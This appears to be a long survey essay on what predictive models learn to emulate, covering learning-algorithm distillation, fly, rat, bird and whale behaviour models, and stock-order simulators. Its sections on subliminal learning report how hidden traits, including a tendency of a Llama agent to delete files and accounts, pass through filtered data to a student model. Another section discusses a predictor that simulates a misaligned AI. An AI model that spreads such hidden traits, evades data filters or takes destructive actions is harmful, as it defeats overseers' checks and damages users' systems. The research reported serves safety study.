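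Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) show in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* that the ideal predictor is again a weighted mixture, but over possible tasks instead of candidate agents. The model estimates which task it is in, then acts as the source program would in that task. When the model has the complete history, only observations and rewards inform this estimate. The source program's actions add nothing, because the program chose them using only that history. A model should likewise not treat its own actions as evidence about the task. If the history is truncated, however, the actions reflect rewards that the model no longer has, and its own actions can mislead it again.

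Ma and colleagues trained transformers on histories with 50 pulls on a gambling machine, then 50 irrelevant steps, then 50 more pulls. A transformer with a short input lost its early experience during the interruption and had to explore again. They then added a second network that compresses older history into a few tokens of memory, and the combined model kept what it had found even after 200 irrelevant steps. It also learned hidden goals in grid tasks it hadn't trained on, which supports the original result.

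### How much of the learning carries over?

A model trained on a mixture of tasks could also do very well just by identifying which of those tasks it is in and repeating what works there. It would improve from one episode to the next as it identified the task more reliably, but it would be of little use on a task unlike any in its data.

The larger experiments are more like the one in *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025), which trained an earlier model in this way on 87 tasks from four domains. On the training tasks, the model improved with practice until it nearly matched the experts. It also coped with moderate changes to some of these tasks, such as gravity 10% stronger or weaker. It did poorly on new tasks. It reached 47% of expert performance when unlocking a door and 31% when opening one with a pair of hands, but scored no better than random on another task and worse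 than random on a fourth.

To save computing time, however, the researchers made these histories from trained experts instead of recording real learning. They added a lot of random noise to the experts' actions, then gradually removed it. Performance rises much as it does in real training, but the rewards play no part in the improvement. Predicting the next action mainly requires working out the task and how much noise is left. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared both kinds of history in a grid world with penalties for hitting obstacles. The model trained on noise-made histories generalized badly to unfamiliar layouts, which the paper attributes to the absence of true learning dynamics.

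Real training histories have problems too. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that these models tend to copy the source algorithm's inefficient behaviour along with its progress. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the model must also keep safety violations within a set limit, for instance by staying under a hidden speed limit. In earlier tests with two simulated running robots, models trained on real histories never achieved a return above zero. In a driving task, they rarely reached the goal.

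Kwon and colleagues trace this to the histories. The source program had trained under one fixed cost limit, so its record contained no examples of how to act with less of the budget left. They wrote a new teacher that explores more when it has more budget left and switches to expert behaviour once it finds its first reward or cost. It bases its decisions only on information the student also receives. Varying the teacher's budget from one history to the next raised returns and lowered costs in two of the five environments. This teacher is very different from an ordinary learning program, and the researchers are now designing an agent for the model to emulate rather than recording an existing one.

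Another test is whether a transformer carries out the steps of a learning algorithm internally. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers on three algorithms simple enough that researchers could calculate every intermediate quantity. The trained networks matched the algorithms' actions, internal states and updates more closely than untrained ones did. All three copies got worse when run for longer than in training, and the worst was the copy of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. The networks had clearly learned some of the procedure, but not reliably enough to keep working for runs of any length.

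The gambling-machine experiment remains the best evidence that a predictor can learn how to learn, because the researchers reversed the regularity that a shortcut would have relied on. Nobody has distinguished as clearly between learning a task and recognizing one in more complex settings, and *Vintix II* replaced the method with one in which the model predicts expert actions.

### A preference hidden in numbers

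In a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it tended to answer "owl".

Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes the same effect with teachers that gave malicious answers. Cloud and colleagues filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, but students trained on the rest still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that some meaningful references got past the filters. The researchers accept that this is possible but say the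 effect appeared without such references. Cloud adds that even the model that generated the numbers can't identify the ones connected with a trait better than chance.

Later experiments use the same design with models that anyone can download. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-7B that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on them without the instruction about the animal. Then they asked the copy 50 questions, 100 times each. The share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4%, at the best setting, after training on numbers from a model told that it loved wolves.

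In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also trained students on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, to check that training on numbers doesn't cause the effect by itself. Those students' internal activations showed almost no shift toward any of the animals, while the shift in the other students grew steadily during training.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one condition, the student was trained with an opening line that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same line, the student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time,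 compared with 13.0% with no opening line and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one.

"Artifact" may still be too strong a word. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, whose training method isn't public. One version of the experiment also involves no language model.

### What the theorem guarantees

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment with two small networks that start with identical weights. Each has outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and a few "ghost" outputs that don't represent anything. The researchers train one network, the teacher, to recognize digits, leaving its ghost outputs out of the training. Then they feed random noise to both networks and train the other, the student, to match the teacher's ghost outputs. The student gets better at recognizing digits, even though its training includes no digits, no labels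 and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. Let θ₀ be the weights that both networks start from, and let θ₀ + Δ_T be the teacher's weights after a small amount of training. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the outputs, on whatever inputs the student trains on, for any small change in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

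Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T,

and therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's change never points away from the teacher's, and it points at least partly the same way whenever the two networks' outputs differ on the training inputs. The calculation doesn't depend on what the inputs or outputs mean. If the teacher's change made it more likely to express a love of owls, copying its outputs pulls the student in that direction, even if those outputs are only numbers.

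The result depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and copying the teacher's outputs won't necessarily move it in a direction related to the teacher's training. This fits the experiments, where the effect appears mainly between copies of the same model.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that, even with a shared start, the theorem covers only the first step, close to the starting weights. As the teacher moves further away, its outputs become more distinctive, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined the later steps in the digit experiment. Throughout training, the steps that copied the ghost outputs still pointed weakly but consistently towards better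 digit recognition, so the mechanism in the theorem continued to operate after the first step, at least in that small network.

### Why this isn't emulation

At first sight, subliminal learning resembles the inference about authors that Andreas described. The student model may infer from the numbers that their author has a preference for owls, and then imitate such an author.

Blank and colleagues give this reading some support. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on a model much like a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its activations. Students trained on the teacher's numbers acquired a similar vector, and replacing that component with the one from the original model removed more than half of the cat-loving behaviour. Adding the vector to an untrained copy also made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, so in this particular model, loving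 cats helps to predict them.

But when Blank and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo, a language model from another developer, OLMo's own vectors for the same traits made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict. Any competent reader of a chess game, whether a small transformer, a larger one or a chess coach, can judge a player's strength from it, whereas the connection between cats and particular numbers arises by chance from one network's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore treats the teacher as little more than a random network for generating data. It notes that minor changes, such as shuffling the numbers in each reply, destroy the effect.

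The traits students acquire don't match the teacher's very well, either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours. Students often came to prefer things related to the teacher's favourite, and their preference for some of these rose more than their preference for the favourite itself. A student that emulated a wolf-loving teacher well would mostly say "wolf". In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), an image generator that used the student to interpret its text prompts drew the student's preferred animal more often than before. It is hard to describe this as the student playing a character in a conversation.

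In the vocabulary of *Simulators*, emulation changes which simulacrum appears, and a new prompt can bring up another, whereas subliminal learning changes the simulator. The contrast isn't perfect, since the wolf-loving student in Nief and colleagues' experiment needed the right opening line to show its preference. Someone worried about emulation can read the data and ask what sort of author it suggests. Reading the data doesn't help with subliminal learning, so it is more useful to ask whether the teacher and the student started from the same weights.

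### From numbers to actions

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether the actions in an AI agent's log can also pass on a trait. They trained a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama, to delete files and accounts when it had gentler options. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks such as producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "purge" and "wipe", or named a destructive tool. They trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

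In one test, the student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or take a milder action. In another, it used tools one at a time in a simulated system and saw the results. Two control groups learned from other teachers. One of these teachers was trained on random harmless tasks, and the other was trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher but with reversible actions.

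| | Chose a destructive action first (plan only) | Destroyed something (tools running) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without further training | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Some of the rise in the first column comes from training on short, decisive plans, which makes a model act without investigating first. Once the models could investigate, both controls stayed fairly close to the untrained model, but the student of the deleting teacher did not. That student still mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

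It is less clear whether this is subliminal learning in the strict sense. Qwen students also made more destructive choices after training on Llama's plans (25.5% on average, up from 16.2%), which the theorem gives no reason to expect. The results also varied widely. Three training runs of the main experiment gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and removing one plan from the data of the 8.8% run raised its result to 27.8%.

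Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself might pass on information. In the three runs, it kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the teacher's 400 plans, but almost all of the controls' plans. The pattern of missing tasks could therefore carry information about the teacher, even if each remaining plan is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred with larger models whose data the filter hardly changed. Ordinary copying doesn't explain it either, since the actions in the remaining plans were milder than those of the reversible-action teacher. The researchers couldn't find what carries the trait.

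The logs in this experiment were also written in English, as plans of about ten words that named a software tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether records of button presses or joint movements could also pass on hidden traits. According to the theorem, they could if the teacher and student began as the same network. Gato and its specialists did not, so there is little reason to think Gato picked up hidden traits from them. A company that trains a new version of a model on an older version's logs is much closer to the case the theorem describes.

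### AI systems the predictor only infers

In the cases discussed so far, an AI system produced the training data. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) consider a predictor that simulates an AI system in its output because it predicts that such a system exists.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests thinking of training data as the view from a set of cameras. For a language model, the cameras are the process of collecting web pages, which records what people put online. The model learns to predict what the cameras tend to show. Suppose somebody wants help with a hard research problem and prompts the model with the heading of a brilliant paper dated fifteen years from now. The model's prediction of the text that follows depends on who would be writing papers by then. If the likeliest author is an AI system that might be misaligned, an accurate prediction may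 be whatever the misaligned system would write.

Predicting the feed from a real camera raises the same problem. If the predicted film shows a screen of code that a misaligned AI wrote, somebody may copy the code and run it. The predictor has no aims in either case, and the danger comes from its accurate prediction of another agent.

Better answers make the problem worse, as some invented numbers show. Say the predictor gives a 10% chance to a future in which a misaligned AI writes the research, and 90% to one in which people do. A fairly good paper might appear with probability 0.5 in the AI's future and 0.25 in the human one. Given such a paper, the chance that the AI wrote it is

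(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 0.18.

If we ask for a paper so good that people would produce it with probability only 0.01, the chance of an AI author rises to about 0.85. Hubinger and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which asking for better output means conditioning on something less likely, which raises "simulation risk", the risk that the model is predicting a malign AI.

Most of the remedies that Hubinger and colleagues propose change the prompt so that a human author becomes more likely. A user can ask for work from the near future, or for something only slightly better than people already produce. The prompt can also describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely to exist, perhaps because a disaster has stopped chip production, or one in which people have learned to build AI safely. These strategies work best if the predictor assigns a low probability to a malign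 superintelligence already existing. When that probability is well below 50%, they argue, conditioning on a good outcome can be much better than just hoping for one.

A good predictor may treat a description of an unusual world as false. Given a news report that every chip factory has been destroyed, for example, it may assign a higher probability to the report being fiction or an AI forgery than to it being true. Making the description more elaborate makes it look more suspicious.

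The argument also assumes that the predictor has no aims of its own, that it reasons about how a document came to exist instead of continuing in a familiar style, and that it predicts misaligned AI systems will write a substantial share of future documents. It might base that forecast partly on fiction about AI. Evidence such as Karvonen's chess probes and the author-naming tests by Desai and colleagues supports the second assumption only for familiar kinds of author. Inferring what a superhuman system that doesn't exist yet would write is much harder, and a model that can't do it would probably imitate today's authors.

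Most people also use assistants instead of raw predictors, and an assistant asked for a paper from the future writes the Assistant character's attempt at one. The argument applies most directly to models that developers keep as pure predictors, for forecasting or for safety. It means that excluding AI output from those models' training data isn't enough to stop them from predicting text written by AI systems.

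## What does a model of animal behaviour emulate?

Researchers can record an animal's movements and sounds, but they can't rerun the animal as they can an AI system. For about ten years, they have trained predictive models on such recordings. The results include virtual flies that court other flies and a program that exchanges calls with live finches.

It is harder to say what these models have learned. A model might reproduce the statistics of an animal's movements but fail to respond as the animal would when the situation changes. Even a model that does respond that way might not represent anything like the hunger that drove the real animal.

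### The virtual fly

Eyjolfsdottir, Branson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Recurrent Representations for Hierarchical Behavior Modeling*, trained a network on a video of ten male and ten female fruit flies in a chamber. Tracking software turned each fly's motion into eight numbers per frame, measured relative to the fly's own position and heading. The researchers also estimated what each fly could see. They divided its surroundings into 72 sectors of five degrees each and calculated how strongly other flies would register in each sector, then did the same separately for the chamber walls.

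The network was recurrent, so it carried forward a summary of earlier frames. At each frame it received the fly's motion and view, and predicted the eight motion numbers for the next frame. For each number it gave probabilities over 51 ranges of values instead of a single best guess. A single guess can fail when a fly meets an obstacle, because the fly may turn left or right, and the average of those two turns is to walk straight into it.

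To run a virtual fly, the program samples a value for each motion number, moves the fly, calculates what it would see from its new position, and feeds the motion and the view back into the network. If there are several flies, it moves them all before recalculating each one's view. Nothing coordinates the group, so one fly chases another only if its predicted motion responds to what it sees. The simulated body has no muscles and moves as the sampled values specify, so a record of movement can serve here as a record of actions.

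Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues measured how well the network predicted one frame ahead. Its total log loss on test video was 57,798, compared with 75,312 for always predicting the overall frequency of each movement. Without the recurrent memory the loss was 74,524, so most of the improvement came from information about what the fly had been doing. They judged longer rollouts by eye. Over 1,000 frames, the virtual flies avoided walls and each other, although the simulation would have let them walk through both. They stayed near the edge as real flies do, approached other flies, and occasionally made courtship-like movements.

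A rollout soon produces arrangements of flies that never occurred in the video, so the network must have learned something about reacting to what a fly sees. But people are lenient when they judge whether simulated flies look real, and avoiding a wall in the same chamber as in the video requires little generalization beyond the data.

A version of the network trained without any labels picked up a lasting trait of each fly, its sex, from the fly's movements and surroundings. In plots of the network's internal states, with each point coloured by the fly's sex, males and females were mixed together in the input and output but well separated in one of the upper layers.

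In another test, the researchers used an artificial fly whose rules they had written. One rule made it alternate between left and right turns each time it reached an object. Predicting the next turn required remembering the last one, and one unit in the trained network switched between negative and positive values as the turns alternated. This is the paper's clearest evidence that prediction can lead a network to track an agent's internal state, because the researchers knew what the state was. They didn't report testing whether forcing the unit to the other value would make the fly turn the other way, but they did try that kind of intervention on a network trained on handwriting, where switching on the unit for a letter made the network write that letter more often.

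### A stricter judge

Two of the same researchers, Eyjolfsdottir and Branson (2026), have since built a much more detailed fly model. In *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting*, they trained a transformer on 150 videos of 1,400 flies, with 19 points tracked on each body. The virtual flies now have legs and sense by touch as well as sight. The model is still trained only to predict, without any reward.

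Many of the real flies were courting or fighting because experimenters had activated neurons that cause those behaviours. In the part of the data richest in courtship, real males extended a wing to sing 6% of the time and simulated males 7%. The simulated males' legs also moved in the pattern real flies use for walking. Yet a small network trained to tell real frames from simulated ones by the velocities of the body parts was right 92% of the time (guessing would give 50%), even within the first four simulated frames. Part of the difference was poor coordination, because the model generates each wing's movement separately. More of it came from movements for which the model predicted a single value instead of a set of probabilities.

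Eyjolfsdottir and Branson also trained altered versions of the model, which showed that a model can do well on statistical measures without behaving realistically. One version predicted probabilities for every movement. Its velocities matched the real ones best and were the hardest to tell from them, but its flies fell into unrealistic poses and escaped from the arena. Another version predicted a single value for each movement. Its flies mostly stood still, even when real flies approached and walked through them, because "no movement" is a fairly good guess for the next frame. Linear probes nevertheless recovered the type of fly and its behaviour from this network slightly better than from the main model, so a network can contain information that its behaviour doesn't show, as with Maia-2 and the threats that novices miss.

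The version that did worst overall received the flies' positions as arena coordinates rather than what each fly could sense. This is discouraging for work on wild animals, because a wolf's tracking collar records only coordinates.

The main model could also keep simulating the kind of fly it was started with. When the researchers started a simulation with a female's movements, for example, their classifiers usually labelled the simulated movements that followed as female too. They found the same for blind flies and for flies bred or treated to court. The model therefore conditions on the opening movements, much as a chess predictor continues a game at the level of skill shown in its opening moves.

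### Rats with a goal and rats with a script

The fly paper also contains a small experiment with an agent whose goal was known. Eyjolfsdottir and Branson took 10,000 runs by a simulated rat that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to go around a wall to a hidden reward. They trained a predictor on these runs without giving it the reward. In the predictor's rollouts, the simulated rat also went around the wall to the goal, and its route varied about as much as the original rat's.

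The experiment can't show whether the predictor learned an aim or a habit. The predictor's 145 inputs describe the walls and the rat's heading and speed, but not the reward's location, so it would presumably go to the old place if somebody moved the reward. The recorded rat would do the same, because the researchers had frozen what it had learned before recording it.

The virtual rodent, which Diego Aldarondo and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, takes almost the opposite approach. Its simulated skeleton obeys physics, so it falls over if its controller applies the wrong forces. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, researchers first used reinforcement learning to train such a rat to perform several tasks. In the 2024 work, Aldarondo and colleagues trained it to reproduce whole-body movements recorded from real rats exploring an open space.

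The recordings don't include forces, so the controller learns by trial and error which forces to apply, and reinforcement learning rewards it for staying close to the recorded movement. This makes the controller an inverse dynamics model for the rat's body. The virtual rat follows the recorded path, so if the real rat crossed the arena because it was hungry, the controller can reproduce every step without representing hunger or even a destination.

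This work provides a kind of evidence that the fly models lack. The researchers compared activity in the controller's networks with recordings from two brain regions in real rats, the motor cortex and the dorsal striatum. The networks fitted the recordings better than the alternative models did, which suggests that the networks and the brain control movement in similar ways. A 2025 *Author Correction* by Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues reported that a bug had removed some of the recorded nerve impulses and led them to exclude cells they should have kept. They fixed the code and reanalysed the data.

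Different patterns of muscle activity can move a limb along the same path, so even a close match in movement doesn't show that a model produces the movement as the animal does. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* therefore compares simulated muscle activity with recordings from mice reaching for water. Its controllers also learn from a reward for matching recorded movements, with or without extra physical constraints. Some of the virtual rodent's creators call this approach "neuromechanical emulation" in the subtitle of *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The approach mostly emulates the animal's motor control.

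Other recent models combine imitation with reinforcement learning to choose movements as well as carry them out. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) learns a policy from recorded animals, then adjusts that policy as it runs in a simulator. A variant predicts what artificial agents and silkmoths would do under different conditions, which is directly relevant because emulation includes behaviour in new situations.

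*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses the tracks of freely moving animals to estimate a state-action value function, which scores each possible action in each situation. By Armstrong and Mindermann's result, these scores depend on what the model assumes about how animals choose, so they can't simply be read as a measure of what the animal wants. The model's rollouts largely followed the real tracks, but they lasted only five steps, which is too short to show whether the model would pursue a goal.

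### Calls that animals can answer

Sound recordings avoid the problem of missing forces. An animal's call is an action, and a model that generates its sound can reproduce that action through a loudspeaker. Live animals can then respond, and they are probably better judges of a call than people are.

The strongest test so far comes from zebra finches. *Zebra finch females flexibly communicate with each other* (James, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 1.5 million calls and found that females respond selectively to each other and quickly adjust the sound of their calls during an exchange. The researchers then built ZF-AIM, a generative audio model that responds to a bird's calls in real time. When two copies of the model called to each other, they reproduced the patterns of response and the matching changes in sound seen in real pairs.

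Live birds also called to ZF-AIM much as they call to other finches. Ordinary recordings, which play regardless of what the bird does, didn't have this effect. When the researchers removed the model's ability to vary its calls but let it keep responding, parts of the exchange became less natural. A revised version of the paper, *Leveraging AI-powered interactive playbacks to decipher rules of communication in zebra finches* (2026), reports that the timing and structure of the calls contribute in different ways. Earth Species Project, which developed the model with McGill University, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that the exchanges could be studied over 48 hours, while most playback experiments last about ten seconds.

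This is better evidence than a convincing rollout, because the model had to respond to a live bird whose replies weren't in the training data. It shows that ZF-AIM learned some of the rules for taking part in an exchange, but not that it learned why finches call. An animal may respond to a sound whose source has no motive. Physics World's *Wild songbirds respond to mathematically synthesized song* reports that wild birds reacted to song produced by a mathematical model that researchers had designed by hand.

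Google's *DolphinGemma*, announced in April 2025, is a model with about 400 million parameters that predicts the next sounds in recordings of wild Atlantic spotted dolphins. It can generate new dolphin-like sequences, but the announcement describes no experiment in which dolphins heard them. The researchers do play artificial whistles to dolphins, through a separate underwater computer called CHAT. They invented these whistles to stand for objects such as scarves and seagrass, and hope the dolphins will copy the whistles to ask for the objects.

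Scientific American's *Building an LLM for Dolphin Chatter* describes a more indirect check. The team can repeatedly have DolphinGemma predict what follows a given sound, then search 40 years of recordings for the same pattern and watch what the dolphins were doing. This could help reveal what a sound is for. But the people watching the video would connect the sound to the behaviour, so the model could be useful without having learned that connection.

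Sperm whales communicate with codas, short sequences of clicks. *WhaleLM* predicts codas from earlier ones in an exchange, and its predictions improve with information from as many as eight codas back. *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* finds that up to ten codas from one whale help to predict the next coda from its partner. According to R&D World, WhaleLM could also use codas to predict what whales were doing, with 72% accuracy, and what they would do next, with 86% accuracy. How impressive these figures are depends on how common each behaviour is. If the link between codas and behaviour holds up, a model could use codas to predict a dive without representing any reason to dive.

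Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) built *WhAM*, a model that generates the sound itself and is unrelated to Microsoft's gameplay model of almost the same name. They took a model trained on music and trained it further on animal sounds, then on about 10,000 codas. *WhAM* learns by filling in hidden parts of a recording, so it produces variations on a sound instead of replies to it. Five experts heard pairs of codas, one real and one synthetic, and picked out the synthetic one 81% of the time. Paradise and colleagues say the synthetic codas may not yet be good enough to play to whales.

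Small classifiers trained on the model's internal states identified which family-based social unit a whale belonged to with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for classifiers trained on the states of an untrained network. But the original music model, before any training on whales, was about as useful for such tasks, so general features of sound were apparently enough. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned about whale families in order to predict their codas, because a classifier can find information about an animal in a network that never learned to predict that animal.

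*Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation* (2026) describes a model that generates calls to suit a given behaviour. The work used existing recordings and involved no new experiments with animals. Because the behaviour is an input, the model doesn't have to infer what the animal is doing, and it can use a label such as "feeding" without learning anything about hunger.

### Testing for hunger

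Hunger builds up after a meal, makes an animal look for food by whatever route is open, and fades once the animal has eaten. A model could predict feeding quite well without tracking hunger, just by continuing recent behaviour, because an animal that has been heading for food usually keeps doing so. But after a large meal, such a model would predict that the animal stays at the food, while a model that tracks hunger would predict that it leaves.

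Neither fly study reports a probe or an intervention for hunger. The closest result is Eyjolfsdottir and Branson's probe for which neurons experimenters had activated. Those neurons cause behaviours such as courtship, so the probe recovers something about why a fly acts as it does, which the model never received as an input. In the courtship data, the probe also had to distinguish between groups of flies that were all courting, so detecting courtship was not enough. But each group may have its own style of moving, and the probe could have relied on that. Limiting the model to 64 frames of history instead of 512 made the probes less accurate, as we would expect if evidence about a fly builds up over time.

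Even 512 frames cover only seconds of video, and hunger changes over hours, so this model would have to infer hunger from how the fly is moving now. Its input also doesn't record food. Experimenters could address both problems by recording fed and starved flies around visible food, training a predictor without labels for which flies were starved, and probing it for the time since each fly last ate.

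The next step would be to change the representation the probe found, as Karvonen did with a chess model's skill vector. If adding a "hunger vector" only makes a virtual fly walk faster, the vector probably encodes a style of walking. If the fly heads for food, finds another route when a wall blocks the usual one, and stops looking once it has eaten, the model has learned something that works like hunger.

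## Is there an agent to emulate in market data?

A model trained on the movements of one fly has an obvious agent to emulate, the fly. A stock exchange's record mixes the orders of thousands of traders, usually without their names. Each order is somebody's action, which makes this record richer than a price chart, but no single trader produced the whole sequence. A model trained on it might learn to act like individual traders, an average trader, or the market as a whole, though the market may not be an agent.

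### What the models predict

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept, and may wait in the book. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available, and a cancellation removes a waiting order. Suppose the best offer to buy is at $10.00, and the lowest offers to sell are 100 shares at $10.02 and 300 at $10.03. The mid-price, halfway between the best offers on each side, is $10.01. A market order to buy 150 shares takes all 100 at $10.02 and 50 at $10.03, which raises the mid-price to $10.015 before any other trader has reacted.

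An order-level model predicts the next message to the exchange. In *MarS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft system trained on 16 billion orders for the 500 most easily traded Chinese shares, from 2017 to 2023. They sorted each order by type (buy, sell or cancel), by price and volume (32 ranges each) and by the time since the previous order (16 ranges). This gives the model a vocabulary of 3 × 32 × 32 × 16 = 49,152 possible orders. With each order, the model also receives the volumes waiting at the ten best prices on each side of the book, and how far the mid-price has moved since the market opened. The model is a transformer with up to 1.02 billion parameters. It takes in up to 1,024 orders and assigns a probability to each possible next one.

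In a rollout, the program samples an order and passes it to a simulated clearing house, which matches it against the book. The updated book becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Users can insert their own orders, and the model continues from a history that contains them. A second model predicts one minute of trading at a time, in the form of a picture. The picture's three colours stand for buying, selling and cancelling, and its pixel values give the number of orders at each price and size. Users can steer a simulation with this model, for example towards a sudden price rise.

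Newer systems follow much the same plan with more data. *M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used about 31.9 billion orders for 800 Chinese shares. J.P. Morgan's *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) was trained on data for more than 9,000 American shares.

### Does the simulated market look real?

Researchers first check whether a simulated market has the statistical regularities of real ones. In real markets, extreme price changes are more common than under a bell curve, one price change gives little information about the direction of the next, and turbulent periods cluster. MarS, M3 and TradeFM all reproduce these patterns.

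A simulation may not need realistic traders to get prices roughly right. Zhang and colleagues compared M3 with a "zero-intelligence" model, in which orders arrive at random and traders have no goals. M3's price changes were closer to the real ones over 10 and 20 seconds, but the random model's were closer over two minutes. In Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues' tests, a random model did about ten times worse than TradeFM over two minutes, so the comparison depends heavily on the data and set-up. Even so, a realistic distribution of price changes is weak evidence that a model has captured why people trade.

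In *LOB-Bench*, Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025) provide a more detailed set of tests. They compare real and generated data on measures such as the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), the volume waiting in the order book and the time between messages. They also trained a network to tell real sequences from generated ones. It scored 0.83 on Alphabet shares, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with about 1 on the output of a classical statistical model. The output of all five models they tested drifted further from the real data the longer the models ran.

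Nagy and colleagues also measured how prices move, on average, after a single order or cancellation. The best network came close to the real pattern, with an average error of 2.45 for Alphabet, while another network's error was 126. This usefully tests how a model continues ordinary trading, but it doesn't show what the model would do after an order that nobody really placed.

### Inserting a large order

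Inserting a large order is the market equivalent of moving the rat's food. Institutions usually split a big purchase into many small orders. Studies of real purchases have found that they move the price by roughly

I = σ Y √(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the purchase, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the share's daily volatility and Y is about 0.5. Buying four times as much therefore moves the price only twice as far. Once the buying stops, the price falls back part of the way. About two thirds of the peak effect remains after one or two times the length of the purchase, and about half after ten.

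Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested five networks on five American shares. They inserted 100 small orders into each rollout, spaced so that they made up a tenth of all market orders. Because prices in a rollout can drift even without inserted orders, the researchers ran the experiment once with purchases and once with sales, and took half the difference between the price changes. They also ran it "blind", with the inserted orders taking shares out of the simulated book but leaving no trace in the network's input, so that any price change was purely mechanical.

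In all 25 combinations of network and share, the price moved at least three times as far when the network could see the orders as when it couldn't. The networks had therefore learned something about how traders react to each other, although they were trained only to predict the next message. As a check, the researchers inserted the same orders into a replay of real trading, which can't react, and found no such effect.

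The reaction was unrealistic, though. The price should have moved with the square root of the amount bought, an exponent of 0.5, but the networks' exponents were between 0.63 and 1.21. With an exponent of 1, buying four times as much moves the price four times as far. For shares in the chipmaker AMD, the strength of the effect, Y, was four to seventeen times the real value. No network showed a credible fall in the price after the buying stopped. In a real market, new offers to sell replace the ones a large buyer has used up, and Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that too few did so in the simulated markets. They tentatively suggest that the networks lose access to the price from before the purchase began. A purchase of AMD shares took about 40,000 messages, but the networks' context windows, the stretches of messages they worked from, covered only 500 or, in two cases, 4,000.

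The MarS and M3 papers both report results close to the square-root law. M3's exponents were 0.517 for purchases and 0.418 for sales. These experiments compared large orders of different sizes, whereas Nigmatulin and colleagues followed the price as each large order progressed, so the results aren't directly comparable. The MarS and M3 experiments also don't separate the mechanical effect from the other traders' reactions, and those reactions are what matter for emulation.

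Models that were more realistic on the standard tests did not reliably react better. For Microsoft shares, the networks that reproduced ordinary trading better tended to deviate more from the square-root law. Similarly, the fly model with the most realistic velocities fell into impossible poses.

### One trader, a typical trader or the whole market?

Nobody knows the true mix of traders behind a real order stream, so Acero (2026), in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, built artificial markets with known mixes. One kind of market contained four types of trader. Noise traders placed orders at random, momentum traders followed recent price changes, mean reverters traded against those changes, and a market maker kept offers open to both buy and sell. The proportions varied between markets. Acero trained a transformer on the orders without giving it the proportions or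 any trader's identity.

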